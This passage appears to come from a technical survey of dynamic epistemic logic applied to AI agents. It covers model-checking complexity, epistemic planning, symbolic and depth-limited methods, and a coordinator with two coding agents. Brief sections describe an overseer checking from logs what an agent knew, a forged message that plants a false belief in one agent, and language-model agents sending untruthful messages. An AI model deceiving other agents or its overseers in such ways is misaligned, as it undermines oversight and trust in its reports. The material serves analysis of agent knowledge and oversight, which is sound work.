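Replacing a long conversation with a summary belongs in the function that gives an AI agent's next local state, and withholding information belongs in the function that gives its messages. An agent that keeps only the summary can no longer distinguish two conversations with the same summary. Modelling such agents with simple patterns would overstate what they know, but it can still show what they cannot know. If b would not know that the build passed even after receiving everything a knows, b will not know it after receiving a summary.

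An agent can also reveal information by withholding a message. Suppose that a reports only passes, b knows this, and messages always arrive. If b receives nothing, b can infer that the build failed. If messages may get lost, b cannot infer this. The model handles both cases correctly because it determines what b receives in each world. But it assumes that everyone knows the protocol. If b is unsure whether a reports failures, the modeller has to include a's reporting policy in the starting state, which adds worlds.

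The requirement that protocols be deterministic is harder to meet. A language model that samples its output can summarise the same conversation in two different ways, so its local state and the messages it receives do not determine its next local state. One could include the random choices in the agent's starting state, but that also adds worlds. The modeller also loses the reduction axioms. Velázquez Cervantes leaves finding them for this version as an open problem, so the modeller has to build the updated model to find out what an agent will know after a round.

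## How hard is it to check what the agents know?

After ten rounds of the shared page, the model for two agents has 236,196 worlds, but the answer to a question about what the agents know may depend on very few of those worlds. A statement of modal depth 3 depends only on worlds within three steps of the actual one, and a ring has at most seven of those. The size of the final model therefore doesn't determine how much work it takes to answer a single question.

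*Model checking* is the task of deciding whether a statement is true at a given world. It is easy for a program that already has the finished epistemic model. The program works from the innermost parts of the statement outward, marking the worlds where each part is true. For K_a φ, it marks a world if all of a's links from there lead to worlds already marked for φ. Each part takes one pass over the model, so the time is roughly the size of the model multiplied by the length of the statement. Checking common knowledge also takes polynomial time.

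Someone who tracks a group of agents has the initial model and a list of action models, not the finished model they produce. That input can be exponentially smaller than the finished model, so a method that is fast relative to the size of the finished model may be very slow relative to the size of the input.

### Checking without building the model

*On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) proves that model checking with action models is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the program takes. "Complete" means that one can quickly translate every other problem in the class into this one, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody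 has proved it.

Their algorithm, M-Check, shows that polynomial memory is enough. It takes a starting world, a list of the events that have happened since, and a statement. What it does next depends on the form of the statement:

- For a basic fact, it looks the fact up in the starting world.
- For "not" and "and", it calls itself on the parts.
- For K_a φ, it goes through every starting world and every sequence of events that a cannot tell from the actual ones. It calls itself to check the preconditions along the way and skips any sequence that could not have happened. If φ is false after one of the remaining sequences, the answer is "false", and otherwise it is "true".
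- For [e] φ, it checks the precondition of e. If that holds, it adds e to the list and checks φ.

Take the lossy message about the build again. The build passed, the message arrived, and we ask whether a knows that b knows p.

1. Agent a can tell w from v but cannot tell *passed*, *failed* and *lost* apart. Since *failed* cannot happen in w, M-Check has to look at (w, *passed*) and (w, *lost*).
2. At (w, *passed*), the only alternative for b would be (v, *passed*), which is impossible. So b knows p there.
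3. At (w, *lost*), b cannot rule out (v, *lost*), where p is false. So b does not know p there, and the answer is "false".

M-Check never builds the four-world model. Each call has a smaller input than the call that made it, so the number of unfinished calls is at most proportional to the size of the original input. Each unfinished call stores only its place in its loops.

M-Check saves memory but not time. In an earlier example, agent a sends b ten test results in ten messages, any of which may get lost. Suppose all ten arrive, and we ask whether a knows that b knows that a knows whether the third test passed. For the outermost "a knows", M-Check goes through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, because a cannot tell which messages arrived. For each sequence, it then goes through the test results that b cannot rule out. A message that arrived leaves one possible result and a lost one leaves two, which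 makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases in total. In each of these, it goes through a's 1,024 sequences again, so it checks the third test's result about 60 million times. The finished model has only 1,048,576 worlds, but M-Check revisits them because it does not store the answers.

The reduction axioms also avoid building the model, but Aucher and Schwarzentruber point out that rewriting can make a statement exponentially longer.

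### Where the difficulty comes from

A game with coins shows why even a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to be fast. Suppose there are m agents and m coins. Someone flips the coins one at a time, and everyone except agent 1 sees coin 1, everyone except agent 2 sees coin 2, and so on. Each flip is an action model with two events, which all but one agent can tell apart. The model starts with one world and has 2ᵐ after the last flip, which is over a billion for 30 coins.

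Agent 1's link leads from any world to the one that differs only in coin 1. "Agent 1 knows φ" therefore means that φ is true whichever way coin 1 landed, and "agent 2 considers φ possible" means that φ is true for at least one way coin 2 could have landed. So we can translate "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ such that x₁ and x₂ differ" into "agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers it possible that the coins differ". Longer statements with "for every" and "there is" in any order are called quantified Boolean formulas. Deciding whether they are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and a program that could quickly check what the agents know could also solve this problem quickly.

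Aucher and Schwarzentruber also used quantified Boolean formulas, but their proof needs statements that leave open which of two events happens. Tracking, where the history is fixed, could therefore still have been easier. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) study an observer who sees a known sequence of actions and then asks one question about what the agents believe. They prove that this problem is also PSPACE-complete, even if every relation is an equivalence relation and there is only one actual event at each step. Their proof is much like the one in the coin example, except that no event changes a fact.

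### Fewer agents, simpler messages

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic with S5 Models*, de Haan and van de Pol (2018) examined which restrictions make the problem easier when all relations are equivalence relations:

| Agents | Actual event at each step | Events can change facts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | fixed | no | polynomial time |
| one | fixed | yes | at least as hard as any problem in NP |
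| one | several possible | yes or no | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more | fixed or several possible | yes or no | PSPACE-complete |

The first case is easy because only the worlds linked to the actual one matter, and any two of those with the same facts are duplicates. Messages can remove worlds from this set but not add any, so the contracted model never has more worlds than the original.

This stops working with two agents, because worlds with the same facts can then differ in what one agent knows about the other. De Haan and van de Pol need only three basic facts for their proof. They represent each variable of a quantified Boolean formula by a chain of worlds whose links alternate between agents a and b, and the chain's length identifies the variable.

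The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every message is a semi-private announcement, like the encrypted build result that c saw but could not read. De Haan and van de Pol allow a message's two possible contents to both be true, so the number of worlds can still double with each message. If the two contents can never both be true, as in the build example, the model never grows, and building and checking it takes polynomial time.

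Charrier and Schwarzentruber prove in *Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Common Knowledge* that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when questions about common knowledge are included. Answering these questions can require following a chain of links through exponentially many worlds, too many to store. Their algorithm guesses a world in the middle of the chain and checks each half separately, splitting the halves in the same way. For a model with 236,196 worlds, 18 rounds of halving are enough, and the algorithm needs to store only one midpoint per round.

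### Which quantities have to stay small?

A PSPACE-completeness result concerns the worst case over all inputs, and real inputs may be small in some respect that matters. Van de Pol and colleagues therefore looked at seven quantities: the number of agents, basic facts, updates and events per action model, the size of the preconditions, and the length and modal depth of the statement. They call the problem *fixed-parameter tractable* for some of these if the running time is at most

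f(k) × p(n),

where k is the sum of the chosen quantities, n is the size of the whole input, f is any computable function, and p is a polynomial. The time may then explode as k grows, but not as the rest of the input grows.

Researchers found one basic combination of limits that keeps checking manageable, which is to restrict both the number of events per action model and the number of updates. With at most e events per action model and u updates, the final model is at most eᵘ times as large as the initial one. Building it and checking the statement takes time eᵘ multiplied by a polynomial. The number of agents and the length of the statement then have little effect on the running time. But with three events per message, eᵘ is 59,049 for ten messages and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty.

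Limiting only one of the two is not enough, even together with several other limits. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, all of these combinations are intractable:

| Kept small | Allowed to grow |
|---|---|
| agents, preconditions, events, statement | updates, basic facts |
| preconditions, events, statement, basic facts | updates, agents |
| agents, events, statement, basic facts | updates, preconditions |
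| agents, preconditions, statement, updates | events, basic facts |
| preconditions, modal depth, basic facts, updates | events, agents, length of the statement |
| agents, statement, basic facts, updates | events, preconditions |

Van de Pol and colleagues were interested in how people reason about each other's minds. In this model, the problem is NP-hard even for statements with a single level of knowledge or belief, because the updates can create a world for every combination of facts, and the question can be whether an agent considers some suitable combination possible. The problem can therefore be hard in this model without the many levels of "I think that you think" that many psychologists suspect make such reasoning hard.

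Their analysis left 14 of the 128 possible combinations open. Bolander and Lequen (2022) settled these in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* and found most of them intractable. The journal published a correction to the paper in 2025.

Checking is tractable in the technical sense even when action models have many events, as long as five other quantities are small: the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the number of updates, the modal depth of the preconditions and the modal depth of the statement being checked. Bolander gives a search algorithm whose running time depends on these five, but the bound on that time can be enormous. With ten updates, preconditions of depth 1 and a statement of depth 2, it is a tower of 13 exponentials.

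Not every long history is hard to check. Bolander and Lequen note that the coordinated attack problem is far from the worst case. In their version, each message adds only one world, so one can build the whole model even after thousands of messages.

### When the sequence of actions is not given

So far, the history has been part of the input. In planning, the input is instead a list of available actions and a goal, such as "b knows the result and c does not", and the question is whether some sequence of the actions achieves the goal. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, call the tracking problem "plan verification", since checking a proposed plan is the same task as checking a known history.

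Planning stays in PSPACE if the length of the plan is limited. Charrier and Schwarzentruber show that one can write "some sequence of n of these actions makes p common knowledge" as a single statement and give it to a model checker. There may be exponentially many sequences, but the checker can try them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

Planning with several agents is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly solve every planning problem. Bolander and Andersen (2011) proved this in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* by making a group of agents simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Their epistemic model has one world for each cell of the tape that the machine has used. The worlds form a row in which the links of two agents alternate. Facts at the worlds record the symbol in each cell, the machine's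 position and its state. Each action carries out one step of the machine and adds a world if the machine moves past the end of the row. The goal is for the machine to stop, so a plan exists exactly when the machine eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine.

The construction needs at least two agents. If a single agent's relation linked every pair of neighbouring worlds in the row, it would link all the worlds to each other, and the cells would have no order. Bolander and Andersen prove that planning with a single agent is decidable, because there are only finitely many different contracted models.

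Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make planning with several agents decidable. Aucher and Bolander show in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that the problem is undecidable even with just two agents whose actions change only knowledge, not facts. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* reports that it becomes decidable if preconditions mention only facts. If the actions also don't change facts, it is PSPACE-complete, like tracking.

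The plan existence problem remained open for years in the case where preconditions have modal depth at most 1 and no action changes a fact. Achilleos (2026) showed in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that this case is undecidable too. This case is important for agents that talk to each other, because even an acknowledgement has a precondition of depth 1 (b can send one only if b knows the result).

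### What an overseer has to solve, and what an agent has to solve

Suppose that agent b released a new version of the program, and an overseer with complete logs wants to know whether b knew at the time that c had not reviewed it. The overseer can search the logs to find out whether c's message reached b, but what b knew also depends on what else could have happened without b noticing. To track b's knowledge, the overseer therefore needs the action models as well as the logs, and in the worst case the check is PSPACE-complete.

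Gaps in the log leave several histories possible, and the overseer has to check the statement for each one. There may be exponentially many, but the problem stays in PSPACE because a program can check them one at a time.

Guarantees about the future are harder to check. An overseer may want to know whether the agents could ever reach a state in which a and b both know a password and c does not know that they do. This is a planning problem with the agents' possible actions as the available moves, so it is undecidable in general. Such questions are decidable for systems with a fixed, finite description, but answering them can take a lot of computation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) consider statements about what happens over time, such as "a always eventually replies". Checking these against every possible run of a system is PSPACE-complete. If the statements can also mention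 what agents know, the complexity is in general non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

An agent choosing its next message has a smaller task if it looks only one step ahead. With five possible messages, it has five tracking problems to solve, adding each message to the history separately and checking whether its goal would then be true. But unlike an overseer with full logs, the agent may not know which of its earlier messages arrived, so it has to check that the goal would be true in every world it cannot rule out.

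An agent planning a whole conversation may need the others to carry out parts of the plan without being told to. Charrier and Schwarzentruber show how to express this for a plan of fixed length: agent a knows that after its own step, agent b will know that the goal will be true after b's step. A model checker can test this statement like any other.

With no limit on the conversation's length, the agent can try all plans of one message, then all plans of two, and so on. This search will find a plan if one exists, but it may never end if there is none. Bolander and Andersen think this can be good enough in practice, since a planner inside a working agent would usually have a time limit.

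## What can keep the models small, and what is lost?

A planner with a time limit gets further if the models it stores are small. Some methods shrink a model, or store it more compactly, without changing the answers to questions about what the agents know. Others are faster because they leave out part of what the agents know.

### Contraction after every message

The simplest method is to contract the model after each update instead of once at the end. This is safe because bisimilar models stay bisimilar when the same event happens in both, so no errors build up. In the earlier example where a sends b the same build result ten times and never gets a reply, product update produces 2,048 worlds, which contraction reduces to four. A program that contracts after every message never has to store more than eight, because each message doubles the four worlds and contraction merges them back into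 four.

To find the duplicates, the program first groups worlds that have the same facts. It then splits a group whenever only some of its worlds have a link for a given agent to a particular group. When no more splits are possible, the worlds still grouped together are duplicates.

Planners also need to recognise situations they have already examined. According to *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann found a way to do the splitting in a fixed order, so that bisimilar models always have identical contractions. The planner then only has to check whether it has already stored the same model.

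Besides losing distributed knowledge, contraction requires the program to build each updated model before shrinking it. It also removes only duplicate worlds, so the shared page still needs 236,196 worlds after ten rounds.

### Building only the worlds in reach

The pointed update of Schlögl and colleagues avoids building some worlds. It starts with one pair, the actual world and the event that really happened. It then repeatedly adds every possible pair that an agent's link leads to from a pair already in the model, until there are none left to add. The result is bisimilar to that of product update. In the earlier example where a repeatedly gets a private message that b does not notice, the pointed update never builds more than three worlds, so there is nothing to delete afterwards.

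This saving comes from b's one-way links. If chains of links connect the actual world to all the others, as they do on the shared page, a pointed update keeps every world. A pointed update also doesn't merge duplicates, so it still gives 2,048 worlds when agent a sends the same result ten times over a bad channel. The modeller must also specify which world is actual, so an overseer whose log has gaps would have to start from every history consistent with the log.

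Schlögl and colleagues developed pointed updates as part of a method for keeping messages private. Product update applies an action model to the whole epistemic model, which all the agents are usually assumed to know. A private message can then affect the beliefs of agents who should not have noticed it. A careful modeller can prevent this, as we did with the *nothing* event for agent c, but there was no standard procedure for doing so. Their method starts from a statement of what the message should make someone believe and constructs an action model that changes only those beliefs.

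Suppose that none of a, b and c has seen the build result, and that they all know this. A forged message now makes b believe that c believes the build passed, and neither a nor c notices. We cannot model this as a private message to b with the precondition "c believes p", because there is no world in the model where c believes p. Agent b would have no possible worlds left and would believe everything. The procedure instead creates a separate event for each level of belief in the goal, "b believes that c believes p":

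| Event | Precondition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| *actual* | none | what really happens |
| *b's view* | none | what b believes |
| *c's view, according to b* | p | what b believes that c believes |
| *nothing* | none | what everyone else believes |

Agent b's link leads from *actual* to *b's view*, and c's link leads from there to *c's view, according to b*. Each view also has a link to itself for its own agent. All other links lead to *nothing*, the event that leaves the old model unchanged. A pointed update with these four events turns the two-world model into one with six worlds. Agent b now believes that c believes p, but is still unsure whether p is true. Agents a and c believe exactly what they did before.

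Schlögl and colleagues prove that their method always makes the goal true and preserves the truth values of statements independent of the goal. It also avoids giving agents contradictory beliefs wherever possible. But it deals with belief rather than knowledge, since after the update no agent's links lead to the actual world. It also works only for goals that add beliefs. It cannot make an agent start to doubt something, or achieve a goal such as "b believes p or b believes q", which could come true in more than one way.

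### Storing a formula instead of a list

Symbolic model checking keeps all the worlds without listing them. It describes them with a Boolean formula, much as "the whole numbers from one to a million" describes a million numbers in a few words. Gattinger (2018), in *New Directions in Model Checking Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, develops this approach and a program for it called SMCDEL. A model, called a knowledge structure, has three parts:

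- a list of variables, each of which is either true or false;
- a formula called the state law, which says which combinations of values are possible;
- for each agent, the set of variables that the agent observes.

Every combination of variable values that the state law allows is a world. Two worlds look the same to an agent if all the variables it observes have the same values in both.

For the build, one variable is enough to start with. It is p, which a observes and b does not, and the law allows both values. Now a sends b the result over an unreliable channel. We add two variables, x for "b reads 'passed'" and y for "b reads 'failed'", and let b observe both. The new state law is

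(x → p) ∧ (y → ¬p).

It allows four of the eight combinations:

| p | x | y | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | (w, *passed*) |
| true | false | false | (w, *lost*) |
| false | false | false | (v, *lost*) |
| false | false | true | (v, *failed*) |

Agent a observes only p, so it cannot tell the first two rows apart, or the last two. Agent b observes x and y, so it cannot tell the middle two rows apart. These relations form the same four-world chain that product update gave.

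SMCDEL can also replace a statement about knowledge with one about the variables. It translates K_b p by checking whether p must be true, given the law and the values that b observes. If x is true, the law rules out a false p. If x is false, the law allows p to be false only when b has not ruled that out, so the result also depends on y.

Neither value of y rules out a false p, so b does not know p in that case. K_b p therefore reduces to x: b knows the build passed exactly when b reads "passed". K_a K_b p is false in every world, because the message could always have been lost and so what a observes never guarantees x. These translations hold only for the current model, and SMCDEL has to work out new ones after the next message.

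The symbolic version can be much smaller than the full model. When a sends b ten separate test results over an unreliable channel, the full model has 1,048,576 worlds. The symbolic version has 30 variables, one for each result and two for each message, and a law made up of 20 short implications.

SMCDEL stores the law as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that branches on one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and stores repeated parts only once. Equivalent formulas have identical diagrams, so formulas are easy to compare once their diagrams are built. But building a diagram can be hard, and in the worst case the diagram's size is exponential in the number of variables. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) uses a variant, the zero-suppressed decision diagram, which leaves out variables that have to be false.

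Even the shared page has a compact description. After ten rounds, each agent can distinguish 118,098 situations, and each situation leaves two neighbouring worlds of the ring possible. We can number each agent's situations in order around the ring, using 17 true-or-false variables per agent. Under the law, b's number is then either the same as a's or one higher, starting again from zero at the end, and the build results depend on which quarter of the ring the world is in. Adding a variable for each of the two build results gives 36 variables, which describe 236,196 worlds that contraction cannot reduce. But we could write this law only because we already knew the shape of the ring, and the action model with six events had the same drawback.

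### How fast is the symbolic method?

Gattinger tested SMCDEL on logic puzzles with many agents. In one, logicians are asked in turn whether everybody wants a beer, and each knows only whether they want one themselves. With 400 logicians there are 2⁴⁰⁰ worlds at the start, and SMCDEL needed 2.87 seconds.

In another puzzle, some cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning who. Each pair secretly flips a coin. Everyone then announces whether they saw an odd or even number of heads, except that anyone who paid gives the opposite answer. Two people see each coin, so the coins cancel out when the answers are combined, which leaves only whether someone paid. With 160 cryptographers the model has 12,881 variables, and the check took 8.1 seconds when the program treated all the answers as one combined announcement.

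Both puzzles have simple rules that are the same for every agent, which helps keep the diagrams small. Messages that leave some agents with false beliefs need a more general encoding, in which a formula describes each agent's links. This encoding was slower in Gattinger's tests, but with twelve muddy children it still took only about 15 seconds, while an older program that lists the worlds took 200.

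The compact format makes checking a single statement harder in the worst case. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) prove that checking a statement on a symbolic model is PSPACE-complete, even if no messages are sent. With a full list of worlds, the same task takes polynomial time. Their proof works like the coin game from the previous section, with variables in place of coins.

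The full list can still be exponentially longer than the symbolic description, so this does not make it a better choice. Once messages are included, checking is PSPACE-complete in both formats. Behnke and colleagues recommend describing a system symbolically from the start, because translating a finished list of worlds would require the memory the method is meant to save.

### Limiting how deeply agents reason

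The remaining methods save space by discarding some of the model's information. One keeps only what is needed for statements up to a chosen modal depth k, so the program can merge worlds that differ only on statements deeper than k.

Bolander and Burigana show that the standard contraction does not give the smallest possible model, because it merges two worlds only if they agree on all statements up to depth k. When a statement of depth k is evaluated at the actual world, only its parts of depth k − 3 or less are evaluated at a world three steps away. Worlds further away therefore need to agree on less, and the improved contraction uses this to merge more of them.

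The acknowledgement chain shows how much this can save and what it loses. After ten messages, the full model has 22 worlds. If all ten arrived, the build passed in every world within ten steps of the actual one. For any k up to ten, the program can therefore replace the whole model with a single world where p is true, without changing the truth value of any statement about p or the agents' knowledge of it up to depth k. But this makes p common knowledge in the model, which no number of acknowledgements can do in reality, and so removes the uncertainty that stops the two generals from attacking.

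The muddy children puzzle raises a similar problem. If five children are muddy, their father's announcement only affects statements of depth 5 or more. With a depth limit of 3, the models before and after the announcement are the same, so a program using them could not show how the children eventually work out that they are muddy.

Each message can also reduce the depth at which the model still gives correct answers. If a message has a precondition of depth d, whether a statement of depth k is true after the message can depend on statements of depth k + d about the situation before it. The program may have to start with a limit of 12 to answer questions of depth 2 after ten messages with preconditions of depth 1. A planner can begin with a low limit and raise it if it finds no plan, but no finite limit is enough for common knowledge in general.

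### Storing what agents see

Another approach records who knows what directly, without possible worlds. In the restricted logic EL-O, the basic statements are facts and statements about who sees them. S_b p means "b sees whether p is true", and S_a S_b p means "a sees whether b sees whether p is true". Agent b knows p when p is true and b sees whether it is.

After b has received the build result over an unreliable channel, five values describe the situation up to depth 2:

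| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| p | true |
| S_a p | true |
| S_b p | true |
| S_b S_a p | true |
| S_a S_b p | false |

Further messages about the build can change these values, but the list gets longer only if we add facts or agents, or track more levels of what agents know about each other's knowledge.

In exchange, EL-O cannot express that an agent knows how two facts are connected without knowing whether either is true. In the earlier release-script example, b knows that the new version is live if and only if the build passed, but does not know whether either is true. In EL-O, b sees neither fact. If b later finds out that the version is live, b cannot infer from the five values or their counterparts for the new fact that the build passed. The modeller can add a separate fact for the connection, but has to know in advance which connections will matter. Gattinger points out that an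 earlier logic based on the same idea has very different axioms from standard dynamic epistemic logic.

Researchers used EL-O in 2025 to model the card game Hanabi, for which the standard logic was intractable. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other hints about colours and numbers. A hand of five cards has about nine million possibilities, counting the order of the cards, and a full model has to combine these with those for the other hands. EL-O is well suited to recording who sees which card, but it cannot directly express that a player knows one of two cards is the red five without knowing which.

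### Belief bases and perspectives

A belief base is a list of statements that an agent explicitly believes. In Emiliano Lorini's version, a possible situation consists of the facts and every agent's list. An agent considers a situation possible if everything on its own list is true there. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all those situations. If b's list contains "the new version is live if and only if the build passed", and b then adds "the new version is live", b implicitly believes that the build passed. Belief bases can therefore represent the connection that EL-O misses.

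A message adds a statement to the belief base, or list of statements, of each agent that receives it, so the stored information grows only in proportion to the number and length of the messages. Schlögl and colleagues mention belief bases as one way to avoid assuming that all the agents know the whole model. The computation comes later, when a question is answered, which can mean searching through many combinations of facts and lists.

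The lists can contain statements about what is on other agents' lists, but not about what those agents can deduce. For example, agent a's list can include "p is on b's list" but not "b can deduce p". A finite list also cannot contain every level of common belief, so the background assumptions about which situations are possible must include anything the agents take for granted about each other.

Perspective-based planners, developed by Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky, store the actual situation as a list of values and compute what each agent can see of it. Suppose a and b both have the build results on their screens and can see each other's screens. To check whether b knows that a knows that the build passed, the planner first removes everything that b cannot see. It then uses what is left to work out what a can see, and removes the rest. If "the build passed" is still there, b knows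 that a knows it. Each further level of knowledge requires only one more such step.

When an agent can't see a value, the planner treats that value as missing. As in EL-O, this loses any connection between two missing values. The planner could try every way of filling in the missing values, but that would bring back the possible worlds. A later version lets agents remember what they saw. An agent assumes that a value hasn't changed since the agent last saw it, so its beliefs can be out of date. The planner then has to keep the earlier situations as well as the current one.

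### How far do planners get?

Planners that work with full epistemic models have to deal with both the size of each model and the number of models they examine. Contraction helps with size. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) addresses the number of models. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani train a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a network of nodes and links as input, to estimate how many actions separate an epistemic model from the goal. Their planner, called deep, uses these estimates to examine the most promising models first.

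To produce training data, the planner explores many sequences of actions and records how far each model it reaches is from the nearest goal. During planning, it adds the network's estimate to the number of actions taken so far. The planner solved 75 of 79 problems using this sum, but only 49 using the estimate alone.

The main test compared the trained planner with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before any longer ones. Both contracted every model, skipped models they had already seen, and had ten minutes per problem. The numbers of models examined are averages over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved:

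| Type of problem | Solved with network | Solved without | Models examined with network | Models examined without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Collaboration and Communication | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 |
| Coin in the Box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 |
| Selective Communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 |
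| SR | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 |

These problems are small. Assembly Line has two agents, who each make part of a product and must agree on whether to assemble it. Coin in the Box has at least three agents, who may look at a coin or distract each other. Typical plans in the test had about six or seven actions.

The network cut the number of models examined by almost three quarters, but the planner solved two fewer problems. It took an average of 1.0 seconds, against 0.9 for breadth-first search, because the network takes time to make each estimate. Briglia and colleagues expect the planner to become faster once the network can evaluate many models at once.

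Both additional failures were in Grapevine, where agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is there. Briglia and colleagues explain that few plans work in this domain and that similar-looking problems can need very different plans, so small errors in the estimates can misdirect the search.

They also trained a network on two types of problem and tested it on all of them. It solved 55 of 59 problems, the same number as breadth-first search, but took 4.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for breadth-first search. In another comparison, it solved 64 of 75 problems, while four hand-designed ways of guiding the search solved between 37 and 62.

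A better estimate from the network reduces how many models the planner has to examine, but it does not make any of them smaller, so it does not help when a single message produces a model too large to store.

### Going back to the logs

A program can also work out what the agents know without updates, using records of their local states. To check whether b knows p, it looks up b's local state in the log and applies Halpern and Moses's definition to all the possible histories that fit that state. This works even for agents that forget or summarise, as long as the recorded state is what the agent actually had available.

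The program can compare local states when it needs to instead of storing links. With ten test results sent over an unreliable channel, there are 1,048,576 histories and so about 2.1 million local states for two agents. A list of both agents' links would have more than 1.1 billion entries. If the program sorts the histories by an agent's local state, it can find those that look the same to that agent without comparing every pair.

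SMCDEL already uses a version of this test. Gattinger defines an agent's local state as the values of the variables it observes, and the state law describes the set of possible situations. But SMCDEL still processes announcements one after another, whereas programs such as MCTK and MCMAS start from a description of how the whole system can develop over time. Gattinger compared them on a version of the cryptographers' puzzle in which each person shares coins only with the two people sitting next to them. The times are in seconds:

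| Cryptographers | SMCDEL, combined announcement | SMCDEL, separate announcements | MCTK | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 26.92 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.14 | no figure | 0.37 | 3.63 |
| 80 | 0.19 | no figure | 37.83 | 465.17 |

Gattinger warns that the programs do not solve exactly the same task, but concludes that the time-based ones are faster on long sequences of separate events. A conversation between AI agents is usually such a sequence, and its messages cannot normally be combined into a single announcement.

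Like the overseer in the previous section, the program needs more than the log. The log records only one history, and if that were the only possible one, every agent would know everything that is true in it. To determine that a does not know whether b read the build result, the program also needs a history in which the message was lost but a's local state is the same. That history has to come from a description of what the agents and channels might have done.

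The program could simulate some alternative histories instead of listing them all. A single history where b has the same local state and p is false proves that b does not know p. But the simulation may miss such a history, so failing to find one does not prove that b knows p. An incomplete set of histories can therefore make agents appear to know facts that they don't.

A complete set of histories can be too large to store. Three agents using the shared page have more than a trillion possible histories after ten rounds. But a program doesn't need to list them all if it has a rule for working out, from a local state, every history that could have produced it. The shared page has such a rule when there are two agents, because they always pass on everything they know and each round has only three possible schedules. Each local state fits only two of the 236,196 histories possible after ten rounds.

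## Do AI agents meet the assumptions the method makes?

Inferring an AI agent's knowledge from a log of its messages requires a description of everything the agents and their channels might have done. The definitions don't specify what belongs to an agent's local state, what counts as an event or when each event can happen, so the modeller has to decide.

### A coordinator and two coding agents

Suppose a coordinator, c, divides a job between two coding agents. Agent a writes a function called *lookup*, and agent b writes the code that uses it. The coordinator lets a decide whether *lookup* returns a list or a dictionary, and b's code works only if it expects the type a chose. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this mismatch as an example of two changes that merge cleanly but fail when they run together.

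Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the technical setup. Each agent has its own context window, which holds the text the language model reads before producing its next output. A new agent gets a starting prompt from the coordinator, but not the coordinator's earlier conversation. Each agent also has a mailbox file for incoming messages.

The narrowest choice for b's local state is the text now in its context window. A wider one adds everything b could look up, such as saved notes, unread messages and project files. If b can open the folder with a's code, then on the wide reading b knows what *lookup* returns before anyone sends a message, because b's local state would be different if a had chosen differently. On the narrow reading, b doesn't know until it opens the file. We use the narrow reading because b can only act on text that reaches the model. Neither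 reading needs to include the model's weights, which are the same in every world, so they can't help an agent tell two worlds apart.

An event is then anything that adds text to an agent's context, such as reading a message or getting a result from a tool. The agent's own output counts too, because it is partly random and could have been different in another run. Sending a message and reading it are separate events. Anthropic's software reports a message as sent once it is in the recipient's mailbox file, whether or not the recipient has read it.

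The assumption about preconditions is harder to satisfy. In the earlier examples, b could read "passed" only in worlds where the build passed. But a language model can write "*lookup* returns a list" whatever its code returns. Strictly speaking, the precondition of that message is always true, so b learns nothing about the code from it. The modeller has to assume that a's messages are true or include a's reliability in the model. Tool results are less of a problem, because a program that runs *lookup* and prints the type of the result can print "list" only if the function returned a list.

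Let p be "*lookup* returns a list", which is true at w and false at v. With truthful messages, the model develops in three steps:

1. Agent a chooses. There are two worlds, w and v, and both b and c have links between them.
2. Agent a sends b a message about the format. Either b reads "list" (precondition p), or b reads "dictionary" (precondition ¬p), or b has not read the message yet, which is always possible. Only b can tell these events apart. There are now four worlds.
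3. Agent a finishes, and the software automatically sends its final answer to c. Either c reads "list" or c reads "dictionary". Agents a and c can tell these apart, and b cannot. There are still four worlds.

```
   (w, read) ——— a, c ——— (w, unread) ——— b ——— (v, unread) ——— a, c ——— (v, read)
```

If the function returns a list and b has read the message, the actual world is the one on the left. All three agents know p there, but neither a nor c knows that b knows it.

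Step 3 assumes that b knows a has finished. If b might not know this, the modeller needs another event, *no answer yet*, which b cannot distinguish from the other two. That gives eight worlds instead of four. None are duplicates, because they differ in the format, whether b has read the message, and whether c has the answer.

### Which histories can action models produce?

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, worked out which systems one can describe by repeated product update. They write h for a history, which is a starting world followed by the events so far, and he for that history followed by the event e. A system consists of the histories that can occur and a relation for each agent, which links the histories that look the same to it. Action models can generate such a system if and only if the basic facts never change and three conditions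 hold:

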